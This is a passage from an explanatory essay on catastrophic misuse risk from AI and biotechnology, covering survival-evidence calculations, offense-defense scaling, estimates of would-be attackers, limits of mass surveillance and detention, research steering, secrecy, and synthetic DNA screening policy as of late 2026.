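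Nielsen doubts that anyone could give people the good uses of this power without the bad ones. *Which Future?* develops an argument from his earlier essay *ASI existential risk* that a deep enough understanding of reality always has both good and bad uses. To design better gene therapies, biologists have to learn how viruses spread and avoid the immune system, and anyone who can weaken those abilities can often strengthen them too. Quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Nielsen admits that whether deeper understanding does more good than harm overall is an open question about the universe that logic alone cannot answer.

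Nielsen also argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that making AI obedient would not solve the problem, because a perfectly obedient but extremely powerful system could help a doomsday cult do enormous damage. He is most concerned with how much power the system provides, regardless of whether a person or the system itself uses it.

But would-be attackers sometimes lack materials rather than knowledge. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. His published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. Nielsen notes that such people are stopped by the difficulty of getting the nuclear material, which governments still control fairly well. AI would add little to the danger from such a bomb unless it made the material easier to get.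 It would add much more to the danger from hacking and other threats where information and skill are the main obstacles.

### Faster discovery and slower defence

AI may also bring new dangers sooner. Nielsen points out that every threat known today was found by "a very slow-moving species", and that superintelligent AI might find unknown ones ten or a hundred times faster. Defences might not speed up as much, because they often need a whole society to coordinate, which it can do only as fast as its institutions act.

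Some rough figures illustrate the effect of such a mismatch. If researchers make one dangerous discovery every 20 years, and each takes ten years to defend against, then on average there are 0.5 threats without a defence at any time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but defence only twice as fast, the average rises to 2.5. If each threat without a defence carries a 2 per cent annual chance of catastrophe, the overall risk rises from about 1 per cent a year to about 5 per cent.

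But there would then be no defence against each threat for five years instead of ten, so the risk from any one of them would fall from about 18 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the number of dangerous discoveries is finite, faster defence reduces the total risk from all of them, even though the risk in each year is higher. That calculation leaves out the possibility that several emergencies at once would slow every defence.

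A common objection is that science depends on more than intelligence. Researchers have to observe facts about the world, some of which take a long time to emerge, so a great many brilliant minds might help surprisingly little. Nielsen accepts that AI could not remove all such bottlenecks, but he expects it to remove many. The biology trial offers some support for the objection, since the participants' difficulties included practical ones that written advice did not fix.

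Nielsen observes that if people can already describe a route to catastrophe, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Any list people make today will therefore omit the routes that only a superintelligent system would find, and their absence is no evidence that they don't exist. This is a further problem for anyone who asks for a detailed description of the danger before taking it seriously.

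### Why confidence might rise

The same formula also supports the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe is possible and a great many people can cause it, it should happen soon, so if it doesn't, that is evidence that it is impossible.

If the catastrophe is possible, the chance that a given person doesn't cause it in a given year is 1 − qs, so the chance that none of N people causes it over T years is (1 − qs) to the power of NT. When qs is small, this is very close to exp(−NqsT), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power of x. If the catastrophe is impossible, T years without it are certain. Observing T years without the catastrophe therefore multiplies the odds that it is impossible by about exp(NqsT).

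The table uses the same values as before, with q at one in a million and s at one in ten.

| People able to try | Chance of catastrophe in a year, if it is possible | Factor by which one quiet year favours "it cannot be done" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 2.7 |
| 100 million | 99.995% | about 22,000 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | exp(100), or about 3 × 10^43 |

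Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the catastrophe was impossible would become 99.9 per cent sure after 25 days without the catastrophe if there were a billion capable people. With 10,000 capable people, it would take about 6,900 years.

People already reason this way in everyday life. Billions of people have had access to matches for generations, and arsonists have used them with the worst intentions. We can therefore be sure, even without a theory of combustion, that a match cannot burn down civilisation as it is now. We have no such assurance about nuclear weapons, because only a few governments have ever been able to launch them.

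By this reasoning, surviving a single year in which a billion people could have destroyed the world would be much stronger evidence than the whole record of survival so far. If AI gives everyone great power and civilisation survives, people will then have good grounds for confidence that people today lack.

### What the quiet years would leave open

The evidence covers only what people could do with the tools they had. If everyone in the world had spent a year with GPT-5.6 Sol and no safeguards, and nobody had used it to break into a network like Zero Energy, an observer might have concluded that AI couldn't do it. Later models did it on every completed run. As long as each new model may bring abilities that the last one lacked, a year without incident on old models is weak evidence about new ones, and the count of T has to start again. Past experience with matches is a better guide because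 matches have hardly changed.

An attempt also takes time to succeed. If a plot takes three years to carry out, the first quiet year after the ability spreads is no evidence of safety, because even a plot that was going to succeed would still be under way.

Another weakness is that q and s are guesses, and the factor depends heavily on them. If q were one in a billion and s one in 1,000, a quiet year among a billion people would favour "it cannot be done" by a factor of only 1.001, the same as for 10,000 people in the table. Survival also can't separate the two values, because we would survive whether nobody tried or everyone who tried failed.

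The uncertainty limits how much a quiet year can raise confidence. Suppose the lower values have a 10 per cent chance of being right and the higher ones a 90 per cent chance. If the catastrophe is possible, the chance of a quiet year is then about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which attempts are rare and usually fail. A quiet year therefore multiplies the odds by only about 10, rather than exp(100), and raises someone's confidence that the catastrophe is impossible from 50 per cent to 91 per cent. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take about 4,600 years, unless people could learn more about q and s in some other way.

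The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. In practice, a billion people might use a handful of AI models, each with the same safeguards for everyone. If those safeguards worked, the absence of a catastrophe among a billion users would mostly be evidence about the safeguards. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and that a failure would make catastrophe almost certain. A year without catastrophe then multiplies the odds by about 1.01, however many users there are. The current record of AI use has this limitation because the public uses models with safeguards, while *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, covers models without them. Once anyone can download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards, the record from earlier years will be a poor guide.

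### The price of the evidence

Nobody can expect to become more confident on average, because the rules of probability require a person's present confidence to equal the average of the confidence they might have later, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This is called conservation of expected evidence. If a year without the catastrophe would raise someone's confidence that it is impossible, then the catastrophe happening must lower it, and the rise and the fall, each multiplied by its probability, must be equal.

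Someone might think it equally likely that a particular catastrophe is possible or impossible. If a billion people get the ability to attempt it, there is a 50 per cent chance that civilisation ends within the year and a 50 per cent chance that it survives and people become practically certain of their safety. If only 10,000 people get the ability, the chance of surviving the year is 99.95 per cent, and confidence rises only to 50.025 per cent. Averaged over survival and destruction, confidence is 50 per cent in both cases, but civilisation is far more likely to survive in the second.

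If the catastrophe would kill everyone, people will remain only in futures where confidence rises. As Thomas argued about volcanoes, the survivors' evidence is still genuine, but it could not have justified taking the risk beforehand.

Gaining confidence through survival alone means accepting a risk of catastrophe, which can be calculated exactly. Let p be the present probability that the catastrophe is impossible, and c the confidence that people want to reach. Civilisation survives in every future where the catastrophe is impossible, and these must make up a share c of all the futures in which it survives. The chance of surviving is therefore p/c, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 1 − p/c. To reach 99.9 per cent confidence, someone who starts at 50 per cent has to accept about a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who starts at 90 per cent has to accept 9.9 per cent,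 and someone who starts at 99 per cent, 0.9 per cent.

The total risk a civilisation must take to learn whether an ability is safe doesn't depend on how many people have that ability. If more people have it, the civilisation only faces the risk sooner. Spreading a dangerous ability to learn whether it is safe would therefore make no sense. If the ability is spreading anyway, as with AI, people alive now should expect a period of greater danger, and those who live after it can reasonably be more confident than anyone is today.

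Tests can provide some of the same information without hurting anyone. The biology trial used a harmless virus, and AISI attacked a company that didn't exist. Such tests help to estimate s for known methods, and a low s is evidence of safety. They can also lower confidence. After the Astra models had beaten Zero Energy, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Tests can't measure the success rate of methods that nobody has discovered yet.

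### When attack and defence both get stronger

The same AI that helps attackers can also help defenders, so s may change as both sides improve. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled how increased investment by both sides affects land invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, such increases favour the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

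A simplified software example shows why. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. Attackers and defenders are equally likely to find any given flaw, independently of each other. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can break in if they find at least one that the defenders miss.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that attackers can break in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
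| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

AI that made attackers and defenders equally better at finding software flaws would make software more dangerous at first and then safer. While both search badly, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of what the attackers find is still open. Defenders who search very well have fixed nearly everything before equally skilled attackers can use it.

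The figures for 2026 would fit the middle of the table, where both sides are finding many more flaws than before. Hinton reports that Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would be a move towards the bottom rows. Larger systems take longer to reach those rows. If a program has 1,000 flaws instead of ten and each side finds 99 per cent of them, attackers can still almost always break in. For their chance to fall to 1 per cent, each side would have to find about 99.999 per cent of the flaws.

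The example also depends on defenders installing the fixes. Greig reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to study a newly released fix, work out what it repairs and attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The OpenEMR attacks came within a day of publication, and a clinic may take far longer to update its software. Finding flaws faster can therefore harm organisations that are slow to update, even while it protects those that update quickly.

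Biology is less favourable to defenders than software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes time to develop, test, manufacture and give to people, so defenders may know about a weakness for months or years before they can close it. A dominant recipe for ruin would be worse still, because finding it first would not help the defenders. If better AI raised each side's chance of finding such a recipe from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the attackers' chance of being able to use it would also rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent.

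## How many people would misuse it, and how reliable prevention must be

Once somebody has found a dominant recipe for ruin, the only protection left is to stop everyone who would use it. How hard that would be depends on how many such people there are. The calculations about AI and individual leverage used an illustrative rate of one capable person in a million attempting a catastrophe in a given year. There is little evidence for any particular number, but even a rough one shows how reliable prevention would have to be.

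### One person in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat could deter. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is about 8,000. His estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement. He reasons that people's characters and circumstances vary so widely that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people will choose it. After the first attack, everybody would know that such an attack was possible, and more people might think of attempting one.

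His closest present-day comparison is to malicious hackers, who have disrupted city services to extort money and caused damage for political reasons or out of curiosity. But he is sure that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would break into a computer.

One in a million is a share of people, not a yearly rate. If each of the 8,000 people made one attempt in the next 50 years, there would be an average of about 160 attempts a year, or one for every 50 million people.

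### Surveys of destructive attitudes

Surveys seem at first to suggest a much larger number. *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) reports eight surveys of 10,921 people in the United States, run between 2018 and 2022, that measured the desire to destroy the established order and begin again. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". The average score in the first survey was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people rejected the statements, but a minority agreed with many of them. The Columbia Journalism Review, describing an earlier version of the research, reported that 40 per cent of participants did not disagree with the thought "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions.

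*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026) reports how 817 people answered a German translation of the scale. One statement describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Answers could range from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 1.60 and the most common answer was 1, but at least one person chose 7. If one in 817 people worldwide really wanted this, that would be nearly 10 million people, more than 1,000 times Bostrom's figure.

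A survey answer is poor evidence of what someone would do. A person who enjoys imagining a natural disaster may not want to cause one. Some people also answer carelessly or as a joke. Bertrams and Krispenz excluded five participants who failed an attention check and three who admitted not taking part seriously. Those eight were about 1 per cent of the people who opened the survey, which makes careless answers roughly 10,000 times as common as the one-in-a-million people who matter here. Even if everybody answered honestly, a survey would need about 3 million participants to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of a group that small.

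The surveys also compare people's answers with their other answers, not with their actions. Petersen and colleagues mainly studied whether people would share hostile political rumours. Bertrams and Krispenz found a correlation of 0.48 between the need for chaos and the belief that political violence can be justified, but someone can hold that belief without hurting anybody. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Petersen and colleagues wrote that their results reflect thoughts people entertain while sitting alone at a computer.

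Most people who score high on the need for chaos may not want the kind of destruction that matters here. Petersen and colleagues see this need as a way to gain status, which appeals to people who crave status and feel they have lost it. Such people need society to survive so that they can rise in it. Arceneaux told Science News, in *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, that only a small group wanted both to burn society down and to destroy beautiful things. A slightly larger group were "rebuilders". PsyPost (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that many of those who want to overthrow the system imagine doing so without violence.

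The surveys strongly suggest that some people have such wishes, but they cannot show whether the remaining share is one in a million or one in a billion.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A few people have acted on such wishes. In the 1980s and 1990s, as Nielsen recounts, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop or acquire weapons that would kill nearly all humans. It had thousands of followers, plenty of money and some trained scientists. Its attempted biological attacks killed nobody, but in March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

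Bostrom notes that Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks both groups would probably have used them. He expects that if a small group could destroy civilisation with a year's work, some group would do so within a few years.

Aum shows that a group with money and organisation can want to kill nearly everyone, and that the cult's limited abilities kept the death toll down. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would misuse a technology that could do so. Most of its followers were not planning mass murder, so counting them all would give too high a figure. Known plots alone would give too low a figure, because people who see no way to destroy the world have little reason to try. A cult has to recruit members, raise money and buy equipment, which gives the police chances to notice it. Most of those chances would disappear if one person could use the technology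 alone.

### How long a civilisation would last

The physician John Sotos worked out what such numbers would mean for survival. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses two inputs. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether on purpose or by mistake. They act independently, and the first use ends civilisation. The chance of surviving y years then has the same form as the earlier formula for years without a catastrophe:

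C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise E, he searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which some 180,000 appeared on at least five papers.

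The table applies his formula to these numbers and to the whole world population.

| People able to end civilisation | Median survival if P is 1 in 1 million | If P is 1 in 10 million | If P is 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 years | 690 years | 69,000 years |
| 180,000 | 4 years | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1.56 million | 5 months | 4 years | 440 years |
| 8 billion | 46 minutes | 8 hours | 32 days |

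The median is a generous measure, because half of all civilisations would have ended before reaching it. With 10,000 capable people and P at one in 10 million, the chance of destruction reaches 1 per cent after about ten years. Sotos imagines a future in which a million hospital staff routinely engineer viruses to treat patients. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would then require P to be below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature may not allow. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

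Writing papers on genetics is very different from being able to make and spread a weapon, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. His counts therefore measure how many people have relevant skills, not how many could end civilisation. He could also be underestimating the risk, because somebody might learn a technique specifically to destroy the world, in which case P is 1 for that person and one such person is enough.

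Uncertainty about the average value of P lengthens the survival times, although Sotos argues that allowing P to vary around its average would only shorten them. That argument holds for differences between people. With 180,000 capable people and P at one in 10 million, the chance of surviving a century is about 17 per cent. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that P is one in a million and a 90 per cent chance that it is practically zero, the average is the same, but the chance of surviving the century is about 90 per cent. Much of the danger in the table therefore depends on whether the residual is real and not just on its expected size.

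Not every weapon would end civilisation in one use. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, with 10 billion people and a population growth rate of 2 per cent a year. Each person has a one in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people. But the model implies about 1,000 attacks in the first year. By a rough calculation, if each agent spread worldwide, the population would quickly collapse to a few hundred thousand, when attacks would become rare enough for births to replace the dead. People might survive like that for thousands of years, but without civilisation as we know it.

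### One miss in 800,000

Suppose that 8,000 people each make one attempt to end civilisation, and that a single success is enough. If prevention fails against each attempt with probability m, the chance that it stops all of them is (1 − m) to the power of 8,000. Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent requires m to be about one in 800,000. A police force with a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt would still let through eight on average, and would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000.

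Children growing up also add to the residual. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if one in a million of them later made one attempt, that would add 13,000 attempts over a century. The limit would then be about one missed attempt in 2 million. If 8,000 people made an attempt every year, the limit would be one in 80 million.

Prevention is more manageable if fewer people would still attempt misuse. If only one person in a billion would try, there would be eight attempts, and prevention could miss one attempt in 800. That standard is still very demanding, but one could at least imagine testing it.

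The requirement is also much looser for weapons that do limited damage. The next table keeps the 8,000 attempts and shows how often prevention can fail while the chance of losing 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, stays below 1 per cent.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes that reach the 15 per cent threshold | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | about 1 in 7 |
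| 10 million | 120 | about 1 in 80 |
| 100 million | 12 | about 1 in 1,500 |
| 1 billion | 2 | about 1 in 54,000 |
| Everyone | 1 | about 1 in 800,000 |

For a weapon that destroys one city of a million people, stopping slightly more than six in seven attempts would be enough to stay below Bostrom's threshold, but this would not be a success, because more than 1,000 cities would be destroyed. If the aim were to lose no more than one city on average, prevention could fail once in 8,000 attempts, which is 100 times as often as for a weapon that kills everyone. People could also learn from the first failures with city-destroying weapons.

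These calculations assume that failures are independent. A flaw that let many attempts through the system at once would be far more dangerous, and a record of past successes could not easily rule out a flaw that nobody had yet exploited.

### A thousand innocents for each plotter

Prevention can fail by missing a plotter or by accusing an innocent person. A system that screens 8 billion people with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent wrongly flags 8 million. Even if it finds all 8,000 plotters, it flags 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Reducing that ratio to 100 to one would require a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent.

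Repeating the test increases the number of people wrongly flagged. If the system screened everyone once a month with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 95 million people over ten years.

A second check could clear most of the innocent people flagged by the first. If it wrongly confirmed 1 per cent of them, false alarms would fall from 8 million to 80,000. But if it also wrongly cleared 1 per cent of the plotters, 80 of them would go free, and even one could be enough to end the world.

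With any single threshold for suspicion, lowering it catches more plotters but also flags more innocent people. Suppose suspicion scores follow a bell curve both among plotters and among everybody else, and the average plotter scores four standard deviations above the average innocent person. That is about twice the gap in height between men and women. To miss only one plotter in 100, investigators would have to flag about 380 million innocent people. To miss only one in 800,000, they would have to flag about three-quarters of humanity. Missing so few while flagging only 0.01 per cent of innocent people would require a gap of more than eight standard deviations.

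### Why rare attackers are hard to find

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that searching large databases for suspicious patterns will not find terrorists before they strike. Companies use such methods to find likely customers, and can learn from millions of past purchases. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the people they target don't buy anything. Banks can learn from thousands of frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to provide a pattern. Investigators could look for unusual behaviour instead, but almost everyone is unusual in some way, and terrorists can try to act normally.

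A low false-positive rate can be misleading. In the days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, searched American records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. His list of the 1,200 people he considered most threatening included five of the 19 hijackers. The other 1,195 were innocent, out of a population of nearly 300 million, so his false-positive rate was about 0.0004 per cent, 25 times lower than the 0.01 per cent above. Yet the list contained 239 innocent people for each hijacker and missed 14 of the hijackers. Asher also had the advantage of knowing what kind of attack had just happened and who had carried it out.

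For a black ball, there would be no past attacks to learn from. In a report to the US Defense Department quoted by the Cato Institute, the advisory group JASON said that nobody can validate predictive models of rare events that have not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon".

These criticisms are old, and both the data and the methods have improved. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the United States has collected petabytes of terrorism-related data over 20 years, and there has been a push since 2018 to analyse it with AI. Chatham House (2019) argued that predictive AI might spare most people intrusive monitoring by focusing attention on the most likely threats, though it warned of bias and of adversaries who try to fool the system. A modern AI model could also recognise a written plan for an attack without having seen thousands of real ones, but it would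 help much less against someone who hadn't written the plan down or told anyone. Collecting more data about ordinary people also doesn't supply more examples of attackers.

Jonas and Harper recommend following leads from known suspects. In January 2000, American intelligence learned that two of the future September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had attended a terrorist meeting in Kuala Lumpur. Both men later lived in San Diego under their own names, and al-Hazmi was in the phone book. The hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards, so finding one could have led to others. But when the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it treated the search as routine and gave it to one agent, who had 30 days to open a case.

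This is a good argument for better detective work against groups. It is weaker for a lone attacker, who may have no accomplices to trace and no earlier crime to draw investigators' attention.

### Detention before the act

Bostrom writes that frightened states might take the extreme measure of imprisoning anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Among people at exactly 1 per cent, 99 innocent people would be jailed for every plotter. He thinks that after a few great cities had been ruined, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. At that ratio, jailing 8,000 plotters would also mean jailing 800,000 innocent people.

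Milder versions would keep suspects away from dangerous equipment and materials, or require only people on a long list of suspects to wear monitoring devices. Neither would help against plotters who were not suspects.

Detention also protects people less well against more destructive weapons. If the authorities caught 99 per cent of 8,000 plotters, 80 would remain free. If the weapons could each destroy a city, the policy might prevent thousands of disasters, and its supporters could defend it on those grounds, however unjust it was to the prisoners. If a single use could end civilisation, 80 free plotters would be almost as dangerous as 8,000, and the authorities would have jailed 800,000 innocent people for very little added safety.

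### The limits of deterrence

Ordinary criminal law mostly acts after a crime has been committed. The police don't have to prevent every murder, because the prospect of prison discourages many potential murderers. But it does little to deter people who expect or want to die in their attack. Bostrom concludes that, for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. An attacker who ended civilisation would also leave no courts to hold a trial, so only those who failed could be punished.

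Deterrence would still work on many extortionists, who want to live to spend the money. If there were 80,000 potential attackers and threats deterred nine in ten, the tolerable failure rate would rise from one in 8 million to one in 800,000. But Bostrom's figure of one in a million already refers only to people who cannot be deterred, so deterrence would not reduce the 8,000 any further.

### Why fewer attackers may not help much

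Governments could instead try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy the world, for example by improving mental health care or drawing people out of violent movements. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be, so the number of attackers it required could be anything from one to thousands, with each factor of ten about equally likely. The range from one attacker to 8,000 covers about 3.9 factors of ten. Halving the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 would protect civilisation only from technologies that need between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, which is 0.3 of a factor of ten, or about 8 per cent of the 3.9. Halving the risk would require shrinking the residual to about 90 people.

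This estimate assumes that nobody stops the attackers. Where prevention is very reliable, reducing the number of attempts reduces the risk in proportion. If prevention misses one attempt in 800,000, the risk is 1 per cent from 8,000 attempts and 0.5 per cent from 4,000. Changing people's motives would achieve little alone, but under a nearly perfect system it could halve the remaining risk by halving the number of attempts.

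It might achieve more against dangers from governments, since only a few of them would need to become more peaceful. Bostrom again doubts that it would help much against a Type-2b vulnerability, in which ordinary people cause the harm for a small private gain. He guesses that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half the population. Even if people became altruistic enough to resist until the gain reached 2 per cent, this would avert disaster only when the gain fell between the old threshold and the new one.

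Screening people's motives is most practical while few people are able to misuse a technology. In the first years after a discovery, perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could use it, and Bostrom thinks closer screening of job applicants could then noticeably reduce the risk. Among 10,000 specialists, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly reject about 100 people, who would lose a job but not their freedom. If governments used the same test on everyone, it would wrongly flag about 80 million people.

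## Prevention that does not watch everyone

Checking 10,000 specialists does not require watching the other 8 billion people. Bostrom thinks such targeted measures could give partial protection against some black balls, but not a general ability to deal with any that might turn up. The measures restrict a particular line of research, material, laboratory or machine, so somebody has to know at least roughly which ones to restrict.

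### Steering research

The mildest measure is to change what researchers work on. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce risk, especially risk from other technologies. Funders can do much of this without forbidding anything.

Suppose a dangerous technique needs 1,000 researcher-years of work and 100 people are working on it, so it will arrive in ten years. A defence against it needs 600 researcher-years, but only 40 people are working on it, so it will take 15. If funders move 30 people from the technique to the defence, the technique will take about 14 years and the defence less than nine. A rival country might then hire 30 people to replace them. The technique would again arrive in ten years, but the defence would still come first.

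Steering is much harder when the same research produces both the danger and the defence, as Nielsen thinks it often does in biology. Markets also steer research, and not always towards safety. Nielsen points out that companies pay for safety when customers notice the danger quickly. Airline deaths per passenger, for example, have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Companies pay much less when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Protection against an engineered pandemic would mostly benefit people who hadn't bought it, so governments would probably have to pay. In Nielsen's notes on Bostrom's paper, the central problem is how to get the institutions of a liberal society, including its markets, to favour the safer technologies.

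Relinquishment, a stronger form of steering, means deliberately giving up a technology. Bostrom considers it hopeless as a general policy because stopping all invention everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Selective bans are more promising, particularly for something with few good uses, such as mirror-image bacteria. But a ban is hard to verify when the work fits into an ordinary laboratory. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons that came into force in 1975, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

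### Secrecy

Once someone has made a dangerous discovery, the next option is to hide it. Governments classify their own research, and a 1951 law also lets the United States government order private inventors to keep their patent applications secret. Several thousand such orders are in force.

Individuals can also withhold information. When Nielsen published his talk *Which Future?*, he cut a section about specific pandemic viruses. All of it was public knowledge, but he saw no good reason to collect it in one place. He notes that critics can call a warning vague if it omits details and irresponsible if it includes them.

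Secrecy does not stop people from working an idea out for themselves. If 20 teams are working near a hidden discovery and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of making it, the chance that at least one will make it within a year is 64 per cent. If only one team is close, the chance takes between 13 and 14 years to reach 50 per cent. So secrecy can protect a surprising idea for a long time, but it barely delays one that many people are about to have.

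Enforcing secrecy can also draw attention to the secret. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had compiled the article from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other people published similar material.

### Materials and machines

Governments can also control the materials that an attacker would need. This works best when a material is rare and has few other uses, like the fissile material in nuclear weapons. If 200 sites in the world handled such a material, 2,000 inspectors could staff every site with ten people. The same approach would be useless for the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story of easy nukes.

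Synthetic DNA lies between the two. Thousands of laboratories need it for ordinary research, but most buy it from specialised companies. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored providers make all of it, so that laboratories would not own synthesis machines. Governments have not gone that far, but some have begun to regulate what the companies sell.

### How a company checks a DNA order

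A customer sends a company a DNA sequence as a string of letters, each standing for a nucleotide, and the company makes the molecule. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the main point for intercepting misuse, because it turns a digital design into physical material.

The company confirms who the customer is, and its software compares the order, one stretch at a time, with a database of "sequences of concern", meaning DNA that comes from dangerous germs or helps to make toxins. The American rules of 2024 required the software to examine every stretch of 200 nucleotides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 overlapping stretches of that length.

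If nothing matches, the company fills the order. If something matches, its staff find out whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the material, as a vaccine laboratory might. They can supply it, refuse it or report the customer. Guidance from the US health department, ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, also recommends that everyone who passes such material on check the recipient and keep a record.

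Many companies would rather use an outside screening service than write their own software, but their customers' designs may be trade secrets. The service's database also needs to stay secret, because it lists dangerous sequences. Encrypted screening protects both. Nielsen mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that offers free screening, uses a related method.

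As a simplified example, suppose the company's software represents one piece of an order by the number 2. It hides the 2 by cubing it and sends the result, 8, to the screening service. The service has a secret key, 5, so it raises 8 to the fifth power and sends back 32,768. The company takes the cube root and gets 32, which is 2 to the fifth power, without learning the key or revealing the 2. The database stores dangerous sequences in the same coded form, so the piece is a match if the database contains 32. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse, and they divide the key between several computers so that no single one holds it.

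This protects honest customers without making the check less strict, but it doesn't help the check recognise a danger missing from the database. AI can now design proteins that look unlike any natural one, so developers are trying to mark such designs at the source. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a trial system from Google DeepMind that adds a watermark to AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function. A watermark can only identify designs from tools that add one.

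### What the law required in late 2026

Britain had voluntary guidance on screening synthetic nucleic acids, the United States attached conditions to public money, and the European Union had proposed binding rules but not yet adopted them. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these three approaches as options for Europe.

The White House issued its new policy on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers,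 report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job the screening software has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would address this gap, but neither had become law. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports several biologists' reactions to the policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but thought some of its wording left gaps. Gigi Gronvall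 of Johns Hopkins University noted that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work.

| | Position in late 2026 | Penalty for not screening | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal research funding, phased in until October 2027 | Loss of funding for up to five years | Bills before Congress |
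| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | None | Possible law on checking customers and orders |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty | None yet; proposed fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |

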